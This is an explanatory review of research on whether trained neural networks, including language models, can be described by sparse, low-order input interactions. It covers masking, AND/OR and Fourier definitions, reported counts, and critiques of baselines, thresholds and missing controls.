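# Evidence that trained neural networks compute through sparse low-order interactions

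## What a sparse, low-order interaction is and how it is defined

A neural network uses millions or billions of learned numbers to turn an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output, and nobody can simply read the reasons for a particular output from those numbers. Some researchers therefore try to explain networks by hiding many different combinations of an input's parts and recording the output each time. Several research teams report that they can closely reproduce these outputs by adding up the effects of a few small groups of input parts. Each such group, together with its effect, is called an interaction. Interactions are low-order when the groups are small, and sparse when only a few of them have non-negligible effects.

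One of the two main formulas for defining an interaction comes from cooperative game theory, where the economist John Harsanyi used it in 1963 to measure what a coalition of players achieves beyond its smaller coalitions. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has done most of the research with this formula, usually on about ten input parts at a time. The other formula comes from the analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of theoretical computer science. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, has done much of the research with it, on inputs of up to about a thousand parts.

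### Masking and the function v(S)

An input variable is a part of an input that researchers keep or hide as a unit, such as a word, a sentence, an image patch or a table column. Masking a variable means replacing it with a baseline value, a stand-in meant to carry no information. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaced words with an "unknown word" token and blurred the hidden cells of images. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces a word's embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent it, with a fixed vector. Any baseline may still carry some information, and the choice of baseline affects how many interactions researchers find.

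Masking is a common way to explain models. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert (2020) fitted 26 existing explanation methods into one framework based on how each removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises the result. Interaction studies have to make the same three choices, and they need to express the behaviour as a single number. For a classifier, this is often the log odds of the correct class, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network gives that class. For generated text, Kang and colleagues measured how likely the model was to still produce the answer it had given to the full input.

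N is the set of all n input variables, and S is any subset of N. The masked-output function v(S) is the network's output when the variables in S keep their original values and baseline values replace the rest. So v(N) is the output on the original input, and v(∅) is the output when every variable is masked. Each variable is either kept or masked, so there are 2^n masked versions of the input, which is 1,024 for ten variables and a 302-digit number for a thousand. The function v is defined for one network and one input, so an interaction found in one sentence may not exist in another.

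### AND and OR interactions

The standard example is the review "Her acting never fails to impress". In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) ran it through BERT, a language model that others had fine-tuned to judge sentiment. The full sentence scored +0.98, and deleting "never" lowered the score to −0.96. "Never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative effect on their own, but the pair had a strongly positive effect.

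A version with rounded values and only these two words illustrates all the definitions. Let v be 0 when both words are masked, −1 when only "never" or only "fails" is present, and +1 when both are present.

An AND interaction is an effect that enters the sum only when every variable in a set is present. Its size is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set, and |S| is the number of variables in S. That number is the interaction's order. The alternating signs strip out whatever smaller groups already account for. For a single word the formula gives the word's output minus the fully masked output, so "never" has −1 and "fails" has −1. For the pair it gives 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 0 = +3. Two words at −1 each would predict a total of −2; the network gives +1, and the pair's effect makes up the difference. Papers also call I(S)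 a Harsanyi dividend or a Möbius coefficient.

The more familiar Shapley value, which gives each word a single score, hides this. It divides each AND effect equally among the words in its set, as *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) explains. "Never" therefore gets −1 plus half of +3, which is +0.5, and so does "fails", even though each word lowers the score on its own.

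An OR interaction is an effect that enters the sum when at least one variable in a set is present. Li and Zhang give the example of a review that uses the words "boring and disappointing", where either word is enough to signal a bad film. For a non-empty set the formula is

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N∖T),

with the same sum over subsets T, but with v evaluated on everything outside T. It is the AND formula with the roles of "kept" and "masked" exchanged, apart from the overall sign. In the two-word example it gives +2 for each word and −3 for the pair. With one word present, that word's +2 and the pair's −3 add to −1. With both present, 2 + 2 − 3 = +1.

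The Shanghai group usually combines AND and OR interactions. It splits v into a part explained by AND interactions and a part explained by OR interactions, and searches for the split that minimizes the total absolute size of all effects. For the two words, the combination is shorter than either pure form. It has an OR effect of −1 and an AND effect of +2, so the score falls by 1 if at least one negative word is present, then rises by 2 if both are.

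When AND and OR interactions are mixed, the split between them is not unique. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, illustrate this with a small Boolean function that can be written correctly as either three ANDs and an OR or six ANDs. They then ran the search twice on one BERT model and one sentence, changing only the starting values. The two lists of the 100 largest interactions overlapped by only 21%. The interactions reported for a network therefore depend partly on the search. Some of the sparsity in the published counts also comes from the search, because it is designed to minimise total effect size.

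### The Fourier expansion

The Fourier expansion describes the same v with different building blocks. For each set T there is a parity pattern, which equals +1 when an even number of the variables in T are present and −1 when an odd number are. (Computer scientists also call this an XOR pattern.) The Fourier coefficient F(T) is the weight of that pattern:

F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S),

where the sum runs over all 2^n masked versions S. The size of T is the coefficient's degree, the counterpart of order. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use this form. Some authors choose the opposite sign for "present", which flips the coefficients of odd degree and leaves their sizes alone.

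In the example, the constant term is the average of the four outputs, (0 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = −0.25. The coefficient for each single word is also −0.25, and the coefficient for the pair is +0.75. Each output is the sum of these four terms, except that a single word's coefficient is subtracted if the word is present, and the pair's is subtracted if exactly one of the two words is present. With both words present, the output is −0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 = +1. With only "never" present, it is −0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.75 = −1.

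| Words in the set | Output v | AND effect | OR effect | Fourier coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| "never" | −1 | −1 | +2 | −0.25 |
| "fails" | −1 | −1 | +2 | −0.25 |
| "never", "fails" | +1 | +3 | −3 | +0.75 |

A Fourier coefficient is harder to interpret than an AND effect. Because of the sign rule, the coefficient of −0.25 for "never" means that the word raises the score by 0.5 on average, over the cases with and without "fails". A Fourier coefficient averages over all the maskings, whereas an AND effect uses the fully masked input as its baseline.

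### Exact reconstruction is guaranteed

Each column of effects in the table reproduces all four outputs exactly, as it would for an untrained network or a table of random numbers. With n words there are 2^n outputs and 2^n coefficients, and each set of outputs determines exactly one set of coefficients. For AND effects, one can solve for the coefficients in order of size, starting from the empty set. The fully masked output gives the constant, each single-word output then gives that word's effect, each pair's output gives the pair's effect, and so on. For the Fourier case, the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove that every real-valued function of n two-state variables has exactly one expansion in parities.

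Papers from a Shanghai group call exact reconstruction the "universal matching" property and often present it as a sign that interactions are faithful to the network. Exact reconstruction alone is no evidence of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues, from the same group, concede that matching is not the ultimate guarantee of it.

The empirical claim begins when someone throws most of the terms away. A surrogate is a simple function that keeps only some terms, and its faithfulness, R², is the share of the variance in the masked outputs that it reproduces:

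R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of v from its mean).

An R² of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and negative values are worse. The claim is that a surrogate with few terms, each involving a small set of inputs, gets close to 1 for trained networks. On three models with about twenty input variables each, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues found that a few thousand of the roughly one million possible AND terms brought R² near 1. One of the three was a tree-based model for diagnosing breast cancer rather than a neural network, so the property is not unique to networks.

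Sparsity and low order are separate requirements. The parity of a thousand variables is a single Fourier term of degree 1,000, so it is sparse but has the highest possible degree. A function with a different effect for every pair among a thousand variables has order 2 but 499,500 pair terms. In practice, both requirements are approximate because real coefficients are rarely zero. The Shanghai group counts an interaction only if its effect exceeds a salience threshold. In most of the experiments in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) set this threshold at 5% of the largest effect. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) use a graded version of low degree in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, where they call a function spectrally concentrated if terms at or above some degree carry no more than a small stated share of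 its total squared weight.

(Some papers use "order" for something else: the number of other variables present while a researcher measures the interaction between two. That quantity is context size here.)

### Sparsity depends on the basis

A basis is a set of building blocks for functions, and the same function can be sparse in one basis and dense in another. For example, if a network outputs 1 when k particular words are all present and 0 otherwise, its output is a single term in the AND basis. In the Fourier basis, the same function has 2^k terms, one for each subset of those words, and each has a coefficient of size 2^−k. With ten words, that is 1,024 terms with coefficients of size about 0.001.

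By contrast, writing an OR over k variables with ANDs takes 2^k − 1 terms, because the sum adds every single variable, subtracts every pair, adds every triple and so on. Ren and colleagues describe a network that recognises sky from any one of many blue patches. The network uses one simple rule, but expressing that rule in the AND basis takes a very large number of interactions.

Full parity, where the output is +1 when an even number of words are present and −1 otherwise, is the extreme case. It is a single term in the Fourier basis. In the AND basis, parity on three words has a constant of 1, then −2 for each word, +4 for each pair and −8 for the triple. No effect is zero, and the effects double in size with each order.

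| Function of k variables | AND terms | OR terms | Fourier terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all present (AND) | 1 | 2^k − 1 | 2^k |
| at least one present (OR) | 2^k − 1 | 1 | 2^k |
| parity | 2^k | 2^k | 1 |

*Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) treats the choice of basis as a modelling choice. Different transforms give different notions of sparsity, and some are suited to modelling goods that substitute for or complement one another. A claim that a neural network is sparse therefore needs to name the basis. The difference between the AND and Fourier bases is small when each AND involves few variables. For example, an AND over three words becomes only eight Fourier terms, all of degree 3 or less. Low order carries over between these two bases much better than sparsity does, because if no AND interaction has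 more than three variables, no Fourier term has degree above 3, and vice versa.

The basis also determines how much error results from dropping a term. Parities are orthonormal: over all maskings, the square of each parity averages to 1 and the product of any two different parities averages to 0. The mean squared errors from dropped Fourier terms therefore add, and R² is the share of the total squared non-constant coefficients that a surrogate keeps. In the two-word example, keeping the constant and the pair gives an R² of 0.5625/0.6875, or 0.82. Keeping the constant and the two single words gives 0.18, the highest R² any purely additive surrogate can reach.

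Because AND terms overlap, keeping only the largest effects can give a very poor surrogate unless the weights are refitted. In this example, the largest AND effect is the pair's +3. A surrogate that keeps only that term predicts 0, 0, 0 and 3 where the true outputs are 0, −1, −1 and 1, which gives an R² of −1.18. Refitting the pair's weight along with a constant raises the R² to 0.76.

R² can be high even when a surrogate omits a high-order AND effect. The usual form of R² weights all 2^n maskings equally, and each word is present in half of them, so an AND over ten words is active in only one masking out of 1,024. Leaving it out barely lowers R² if the other effects are of ordinary size, but on the full input, the only case users see, the surrogate misses the whole effect. A high R² on random maskings is therefore good evidence about low-order structure but weak evidence that high-order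 AND effects are absent.

### Why noise grows in the AND basis

A trained network normally returns the same output each time it receives the same masked input, so "noise" here mostly means small differences in output from one masking to another, which follow no pattern in the words. The AND formula adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs without dividing the total. Ren and colleagues point out that if each output has an independent error, the variance of the error in I(S) is 2^|S| times that of a single output's error. For a set of ten words, the variance is 1,024 times as large and the typical error is 32 times as large, so an error of 0.01 in each output becomes about 0.32 in the tenth-order effect.

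A Fourier coefficient is a signed average of 2^n outputs, so the errors mostly cancel. With ten variables, the same 0.01 error in the outputs becomes an error of about 0.0003 in each coefficient, whatever its degree. The squared errors of all the coefficients add up to the average squared error of the outputs.

The formula that converts one basis to the other shows where the growth comes from:

I(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T),

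where the sum runs over every set T that contains S. For the pair this is 4 × 0.75 = 3, as before. Each extra variable doubles the multiplier, and with it any error in the coefficients. Kang, Butler and colleagues report that their group's earlier algorithm, which looked for AND effects directly, failed in practice for this reason. They now fit a sparse surrogate in the Fourier basis and derive AND effects from it afterwards, when most of the small noisy coefficients are already gone.

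The Shanghai group keeps the AND–OR basis and tries to remove the noise within it. When searching for the sparsest description, Li and Zhang let each output shift by up to 5% of the gap between v(N) and v(∅). *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, uses a similar step and warns that small noise can significantly change the extracted interactions, especially high-order ones. Without this correction, a simple network can look dense. The correction is reasonable, but researchers must judge how much shift to allow, and allowing too much can remove real high-order effects along with the noise.

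### Three claims of rising strength

Papers in this field move between claims that need quite different evidence. The weakest claim is that, for one network and one input, a surrogate with few terms, each involving few input variables, reproduces the masked outputs. Anyone can test this by computing R² on maskings that were not used to fit the surrogate. The claim is about v, so it describes the network's behaviour only for one input and one way of masking it.

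A stronger claim is that the same interactions recur across models and inputs. Lou and colleagues count an interaction as shared by two language models when it appears, with the same sign, in the lists extracted from both for the same prompt. Comparing across inputs is harder, because the third word of one sentence doesn't correspond to the third word of another. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, solved this by using named parts as input variables, such as the nose and mouth in photographs of faces. Recurrence shows that an interaction is not a quirk of one fit. It doesn't show how a network works internally, because two networks that gave identical outputs on every masked input would have identical AND effects and Fourier coefficients even if they computed those outputs differently.

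The strongest claim is that the network actually computes its output by detecting these groups and adding up their effects. Zhang and colleagues come close to this claim when they call AND and OR interactions "primitive inference patterns encoded by the ANN" (artificial neural network). They say the whole network encodes these patterns, rather than particular neurons, and see this as an advantage because they think interactions, unlike individual neurons, carry over between models.

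But v contains only inputs and outputs. A lookup table listing the network's 1,024 outputs for a ten-word input has exactly the same interactions as the network, even though the table detects no phrases and adds nothing up. Supporting the claim about mechanism would require finding the detecting and adding in the network's internal activations, or changing an internal component and seeing one interaction vanish while the others stay. Butler and colleagues make the same distinction. They say their method identifies which combinations of inputs matter, and they leave the question of how the model computes with those inputs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings. Ren and colleagues were also more cautious than the 2026 paper. They declined to call interactions the final explanation of a deep network, and listed distinguishing memorisation from reasoning as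 an open problem.

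## Exhaustive measurements on about ten parts of an input

An input with ten variables has only 1,024 masked versions, so researchers can run a network on all of them and compute every interaction without sampling, but ten variables cover only a small part of most inputs. The main such studies come from Zhang's group in Shanghai and people who have published with it.

### From 1,024 outputs to a short list

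The first step is to choose the variables. For language models, Ren and colleagues took ten meaningful words from each sentence and left the other words in place. For images, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer's feature map (the grid of numbers a network computes from a picture) into 25 blocks and chose the ten with the highest average activation. The other 15 blocks stay visible in every masked version. Leaving the rest of the input in place lowers the measured order of some effects. For example, an effect that needs one chosen word and two of the other words counts as first-order, because the other words are always present.

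The researchers then run the network on all 1,024 versions and record one number each time, usually the log odds of the correct class or of the next word. For longer answers, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* adds up the log odds of every token (a word or word fragment).

Next comes the split into AND and OR parts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, write it as

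v_and(S) = ½v(S) + γ(S) and v_or(S) = ½v(S) − γ(S),

where γ(S) is a free number for each masked version. The two parts add up to v whatever values γ takes. The AND formula applied to the first part gives the AND effects, and the OR formula applied to the second part gives the OR effects. A computer then adjusts all the γ values to make the sum of the absolute effects as small as possible. This is an L1 objective, similar to the one in LASSO, a statistical method that tends to set many coefficients to zero.

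In the "never fails" example, the absolute sizes of the effects add up to 5 using only AND effects and 7 using only OR effects. Setting γ to ½ for each single word and 1½ for the pair gives the shorter mix of one OR effect and one AND effect, with a total of 3, the smallest possible.

During the search, Li and colleagues also let each output shift by up to 2% of the gap between v(N) and v(∅), and Ren and colleagues allowed 4%. Zhang and colleagues set the limit as a constraint, minimising the total absolute effect while keeping every rebuilt output within ε of the real one, where ε is 2% of the average gap across inputs. Finally, the researchers sort the effects by size, count those above the salience threshold, and rebuild the outputs from the largest ones.

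### Early counts

*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) applied the AND formula to small networks trained on tables, images and 3D shapes. Li and Zhang worried that the effects might be "just a mathematical transformation" with no meaning, so they ran several tests, including one for sparsity. They found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input. For the images and shapes they used eight to ten parts, which allow 256 to 1,024 possible AND interactions.

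Ren and colleagues extended the counts to three language models from 2022 and 2023, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters: OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B from Meta, and Aquila-7B from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They had each model predict the next word in the first 1,000 usable passages of SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. They dropped sentences where the model predicted a word like "the", or where its output changed little between the full and the fully masked input, so the counts describe fairly confident predictions.

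The figures that the paper sets against its theory are about 29, 51 and 30 salient interactions out of 1,024. They cover AND interactions only, after noise removal, and they leave out sentences where the average output failed to rise steadily as more words became visible. Those sentences had more interactions:

| Model | Share of sentences with a steady rise | Average count in those sentences | Average count in the rest |
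| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 43 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 80 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 66 |

Combining the two groups gives averages of about 30, 55 and 35, so the exclusion makes little difference. The counts vary widely between sentences, though. OPT-1.3B's average of 29 has a standard deviation of 52, so at least one sentence must have had more than 120 salient interactions.

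A small number of salient interactions may not be enough to reconstruct the outputs, because the many small effects left out can add up. A convincing test therefore needs to measure how well the salient interactions reconstruct the outputs, as well as count them. Suppose the output is 1 − 0.8^k when k of the ten words are visible. Each word then has an effect of 0.2, each pair −0.04 and each triple 0.008. With a threshold of 5% of the largest effect, only the 10 single words and 45 pairs are salient. On the full input their effects add up to 0.2, while the true output is 0.89.

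### The August 2026 study

Zhang and colleagues report both, for a much wider range of networks:

| Type of network | Models | Inputs | Variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifiers | VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 | 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per category | 10 feature-map blocks |
| Language models | Qwen2.5 (0.5B to 14B), distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B to 14B), Phi-4 | 100 sentences on topics such as economics, science and public health | 10 words or phrases |
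| 3D shape classifier | PointNet | 100 motorbikes | 9 parts, such as the seat and front wheel |

The distilled models are smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. To mask a part of a motorbike, the researchers moved all the points in that part to the motorbike's centre.

Ten variables give 2,048 candidate interactions, 1,024 of each kind, and PointNet's nine variables give 1,024 in total. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 in the sparsest model to 79.1 in the densest. The researchers kept only the 100 interactions with the largest effects for each input, added a constant to correct the average error, and compared the rebuilt outputs with the real ones on every masked version of that input. R² was 0.997, with a spread of 0.002 across models.

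The match is very close, though the constant and the choice of 100 terms both help. One hundred is more than the average number of salient effects in any of the models, so the surrogate also includes many effects that the study treats as negligible. The score pools all the inputs, so inputs whose outputs vary widely influence it most. A few badly matched inputs with a narrow range of outputs would barely affect it.

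The number of interactions stayed roughly the same across model sizes. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that sparsity is a basic feature of what a network learns rather than a result of its size. The comparison makes size an unlikely explanation, since Qwen2.5 alone covers a 28-fold range, but it doesn't show that learning is the cause. That would require a comparison with untrained networks. The language models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and none has more than about 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger models of late 2026.

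### Other measurements from 2026

Li and colleagues, also at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, measured four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and eight image classifiers. Three of the classifiers were vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models. Across 100 inputs, they typically found no more than 5,000 salient interactions in total, or about 50 per input.

Their main text gives a typical range of 50 to 150 per input. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and the company UniDT, gives the same range. Both papers cite Ren and colleagues, whose own averages for language models were mostly between 29 and 51. The two papers' own measured counts are a better guide than the range they quote.

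Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Tongji University used the same method on 50 open language models with up to 72 billion parameters. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, they masked the words of multiple-choice questions and their answer options. They report that the top 3% or 5% of interactions match the models' outputs on the masked inputs with minimal error. For their 13-word example question, which has 16,384 candidate interactions, 3% is still about 490.

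The study is a partial replication. The team works at a different university and used different questions and many more models. However, its corresponding author, Wen Shen, also co-wrote the paper by Ren and colleagues, and the team took its extraction method from Zhang's group.

Qin and colleagues also found that many interactions change when only the format of the prompt changes, for instance from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". In one case, the interaction effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When the model's answer changed, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign, and fewer than 7% kept both their sign and their approximate size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most salient interactions were unstable.

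Some of this instability may come from the search, since Chen and colleagues got very different lists from two runs on the same sentence. Either way, a close fit for one prompt is weak evidence that the model has a stable set of rules for the question, because the interactions may describe only its response to that exact wording.

### What the search could produce on its own

The method favours solutions with few non-zero effects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is "designed to encourage sparsity", and it uses 2,048 candidate effects to match 1,024 outputs. For any 1,024 numbers, the L1 problem has a solution with at most 1,024 non-zero effects, so at least half of the candidates can be zero whatever the network does. It is therefore fairer to compare the counts of effects with 1,024 than with 2,048.

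The error tolerance almost guarantees a high R² before any effects are removed. For example, if an input's outputs have a standard deviation equal to a quarter of the gap between v(N) and v(∅), and no rebuilt output is off by more than 2% of that gap, R² must be above 0.99. The main finding is that R² stays this high after all but 100 effects are removed.

The freedom to choose 100 terms is very unlikely to explain that result on its own. If the 1,024 outputs were independent draws from a normal distribution, the 100 largest Fourier coefficients would account for about 43% of their variance. AND and OR terms are more flexible, because there are twice as many of them and they overlap, but even the best choice of 100, with refitted weights, would almost certainly give an R² of no more than about 0.7. Random outputs would also fail the counting test. Under the plain AND formula with a 5% threshold,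 roughly two-thirds of all 1,024 effects would be salient, because the noise in an effect grows with its order. The networks' outputs clearly have a great deal of structure.

That structure could be very simple, though. Suppose a function ignores which words are visible and returns the square of the fraction that are. With ten words, the AND formula gives 0.01 for each word, 0.02 for each pair and exactly zero for every larger group. That makes 55 salient interactions out of 1,024, close to the count for LLaMA-7B, and they reproduce every output perfectly. Yet the function recognises no phrases and has learned nothing. Low counts and a high R² therefore rule out patternless outputs, but they don't separate a network that has learned specific word combinations from one whose confidence just rises smoothly as more words appear. (The group's proofs of sparsity start from smoothness conditions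 of this sort.)

Zhang and colleagues also score the fit on the same outputs they used to find it. The 1,024 outputs cover every possible masking of the ten words, so none are left for testing, and R² measures how well the list of interactions compresses the outputs. To test prediction, they could find the interactions from, say, 500 of the maskings and use them to predict the outputs for the other 524. A dense function would fail that test, but the squared-fraction function would pass it easily, so holding out data wouldn't show whether the interactions reflect learning.

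### Controls

The most informative control would be an untrained network with the same architecture, inputs and masking. Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task rather than the architecture, which implies that a network with random weights should be less sparse. If it were equally sparse, the architecture or the masking would have to explain the sparsity. The threshold and tolerance would need to scale with each network's own outputs, since an untrained classifier's outputs may hardly vary. The training curves from Zhang and colleagues come close to this comparison because they follow a VGG-16 network trained from scratch. But they show only how interaction strength is distributed across orders, scaled to remove changes in overall size, without counts or R².

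Training on shuffled labels would test whether sparsity depends on having a real pattern to learn. Li and Zhang did part of this experiment. They trained a five-layer network to work out a location from Wi-Fi signal strengths, and gave random labels to a growing share of the training examples. As the share grew, a list of common interactions covered fewer of the salient interactions in each input, and a given interaction was less consistent in whether it pushed towards or away from a class. Adding random noise to the inputs had similar effects. The experiments show that recurring interactions depend on learnable structure, but not whether sparsity does, because they didn't measure the number of salient interactions or the quality of the fit.

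In another experiment, Li and Zhang made the task too easy by recolouring a set of bird photographs so that every bird was blue and every background was red. They trained three image classifiers on these photographs, and interactions between several patches made up only a small share of the total effect. So a network can also have simple interactions because it has found a shortcut and ignored everything else in the picture.

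Kang, Erginbas and colleagues also tested a real model that isn't a neural network, a tree-based breast cancer model, and found that it was sparse too. Trees and neural networks have little in common internally, which makes it more likely that sparsity comes from the data, the task or the masking than from anything special to neural networks.

The opposite control would use a network whose interactions should be dense. Ren and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether a ten-digit binary sequence has an odd or even number of 1s, and it reached 100% accuracy on its training sequences. They expected its interactions not to be sparse, but they report an exponent from their proof instead of a count of interactions. The exponent was about 10 to 20 for this network and around 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models. A count would have shown directly whether the extraction method finds many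 interactions when it should.

Li and colleagues also deleted growing shares of the parameters of two trained image classifiers and measured how much of the original interaction strength survived. With light pruning, accuracy stayed at about 92%. Around 82% of the strength of interactions involving one, two or three patches survived, but only 30% of the strength of larger ones. With heavy pruning, accuracy fell to about 10%, chance level for ten classes, and the surviving strength fell to about 10% for the smaller interactions and 1% for the larger ones. These results link the low-order interactions to accuracy much more closely than a count of interactions can. They don't show whether the heavily pruned networks had sparse interactions of their own. Li and colleagues had to extract those interactions to make the comparison, so counting them would take little extra work.

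## How the masking value, the input units and the threshold change the count

Published counts, such as the 10 to 79 salient interactions per input in the August 2026 study, depend on how researchers choose what replaces a masked variable, which parts of the input to treat as variables, how large an effect must be to count, and which of the network's values to analyze. Each choice can change the number and order of the interactions even when the network stays the same.

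### The baseline value

Suppose a network computes v = a × b, and the input is a = 3 and b = 2. If the baseline value is 0 for both, masking either one makes the output 0, so the only effect is the pair's +6. If the baseline is 1 for both, the output is 1 with neither input present, 3 with only a, 2 with only b, and 6 with both. The AND formula then gives a constant of 1, +2 for a, +1 for b and +2 for the pair. Changing the baseline from 0 to 1 therefore turns one second-order interaction into three interactions, two of them first-order.

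Jie Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. (Jie Ren is not the Qihan Ren who led the measurements on OPT, LLaMA and Aquila.) They take a product of factors, each of which is zero at one particular value of its variable. If those values are the baselines, the product is a single AND interaction. If m of the baselines are wrong, it splits into up to 2^m interactions, and the extra ones all involve fewer variables than the original.

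Weak masking can therefore make a network look lower-order than it is. Suppose the output is a product of ten factors, one for each image patch, and each factor is 1 when its patch is intact. Blacking out a patch might lower its factor to 0, while a mild blur might lower it only to 0.8. Under the blur, the AND formula gives each set of k patches an effect of 0.2^k × 0.8^(10−k). With a threshold of 5% of the largest effect, the 10 single patches, 45 pairs and 120 triples are salient, and no larger set is, so one tenth-order interaction looks like 175 interactions of order three or less. Together with the constant, these add up to 88% of the output on the full image, so checking the fit might not reveal the problem.

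Researchers have replaced masked inputs with different baseline values. Li and Zhang replaced table columns and patches of photographs with their average over the dataset, patches of handwritten digits with zeros, and parts of 3D shapes with the shape's centre. Chen and colleagues used zeros for digits and the embedding of a special token for words. To compare baselines, Ren, Zhou and colleagues masked random parts of 20 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They added up the absolute interaction effects in the masked images, subtracted the total for white noise, and divided by the total for the original images. A lower ratio is better because masking should destroy the old interactions without creating new ones.

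| Baseline | Ratio on digits | Ratio on photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Dataset mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred original | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Plausible values given the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

On the digits, masking with zeros left more interaction strength than the original images had. Masking with the mean worked much better there but was the worst option on the photographs. Filling the gaps with plausible values did fairly well on both. However, if two words nearly always occur together, the fill-in can restore the hidden word from the visible one, so masking has little effect.

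### Baselines chosen for sparsity

The learned baselines in the last row come from a search for the values that leave the fewest salient interactions. Ren, Zhou and colleagues justify this with Occam's razor and their theorem, reasoning that if a wrong baseline splits one interaction into many, the right one should produce the fewest. Counting every interaction takes too much computation for images, so they instead penalise low-order effects, which they expect wrong baselines to create.

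The argument is circular when someone uses it to show that networks are sparse. A researcher who picks the baseline that gives the fewest interactions can't then cite the small number as a discovery about the network. The low ratios in the table are partly built in for the same reason. (The early counts by Li and Zhang avoid this problem, since they used means, zeros and centres.)

Setting the baseline equal to the input also gives the search a perfect but useless solution, because masking then changes nothing and there are no interactions. Sharing one baseline across many varied inputs rules this out, but the method also allows a separate baseline for each input. In one experiment, the researchers started the search from adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier. For a small digit classifier, the average distance between the baseline and the original image fell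 from 2.33 to 0.43. The researchers present this as successfully recovering the original, but a baseline that closely resembles the original image can hardly represent its absence.

The method does recover most baseline values when the correct ones are known. On 100 made-up functions, it recovered 98% to 99% of the correct baselines from three different starting points. The correct values were all 0 or 1, and an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 0.5. On functions from an earlier benchmark, it recovered 87% to 92% of the 61 baselines that the researchers could determine. These tests show that the search works on functions built from a few simple combinations. It is still an open question whether a trained network is such a function.

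Learned baselines are a fairly demanding test of the claim about low order, though, because the search for them penalises low-order effects and so should push the measured order up. Low-order interactions that remain under these baselines are better evidence for the claim than the same interactions measured with a mild blur as the baseline.

### Masked inputs unlike the training data

A network may never have seen a photograph with black squares or a sentence full of "unknown word" tokens, so its output on them may reflect their strangeness more than the missing information. Researchers outside the groups that study interactions call this distortion missingness bias. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) showed that blacking out pixels pushed image classifiers towards unrelated classes and kept them from making good use of the visible parts. Explanations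 from LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to masked outputs, became indistinguishable from random ones. The bias was much smaller in vision transformers, which can drop the masked patches from the input.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measured the bias in medical models. Wong also co-wrote the 2022 paper. In one example, an image classifier correctly detected a brain tumour but switched to "healthy" when the researchers masked irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. They scored the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often a model predicts each class on masked inputs and how often it does so on intact ones. The divergence is zero when the frequencies match.

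On one of three sets of medical images, the score was 0.170 with black patches and 0.097 with patches of the average colour. If a two-class model split its predictions evenly on intact images, a score of 0.170 would mean a split of about 78 to 22 on masked ones. Language models had the problem too. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.17 and 0.15 on two sets of medical questions, even after fine-tuning on masked questions. Built-in handling of missing data doesn't always lower the score. On one medical table, it raised the score of XGBoost, a tree-based model, from 0.10 to 0.21.

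Sridhar and colleagues removed much of the bias without retraining the model by fitting a linear correction to its raw class scores, so that its predictions on masked inputs matched those on intact ones. This lowered the image score from 0.170 to 0.009. They conclude that the bias is often superficial, but that it may be harder to remove from some kinds of model. Their score depends only on overall class frequencies, so a model could score zero and still misjudge many individual masked inputs.

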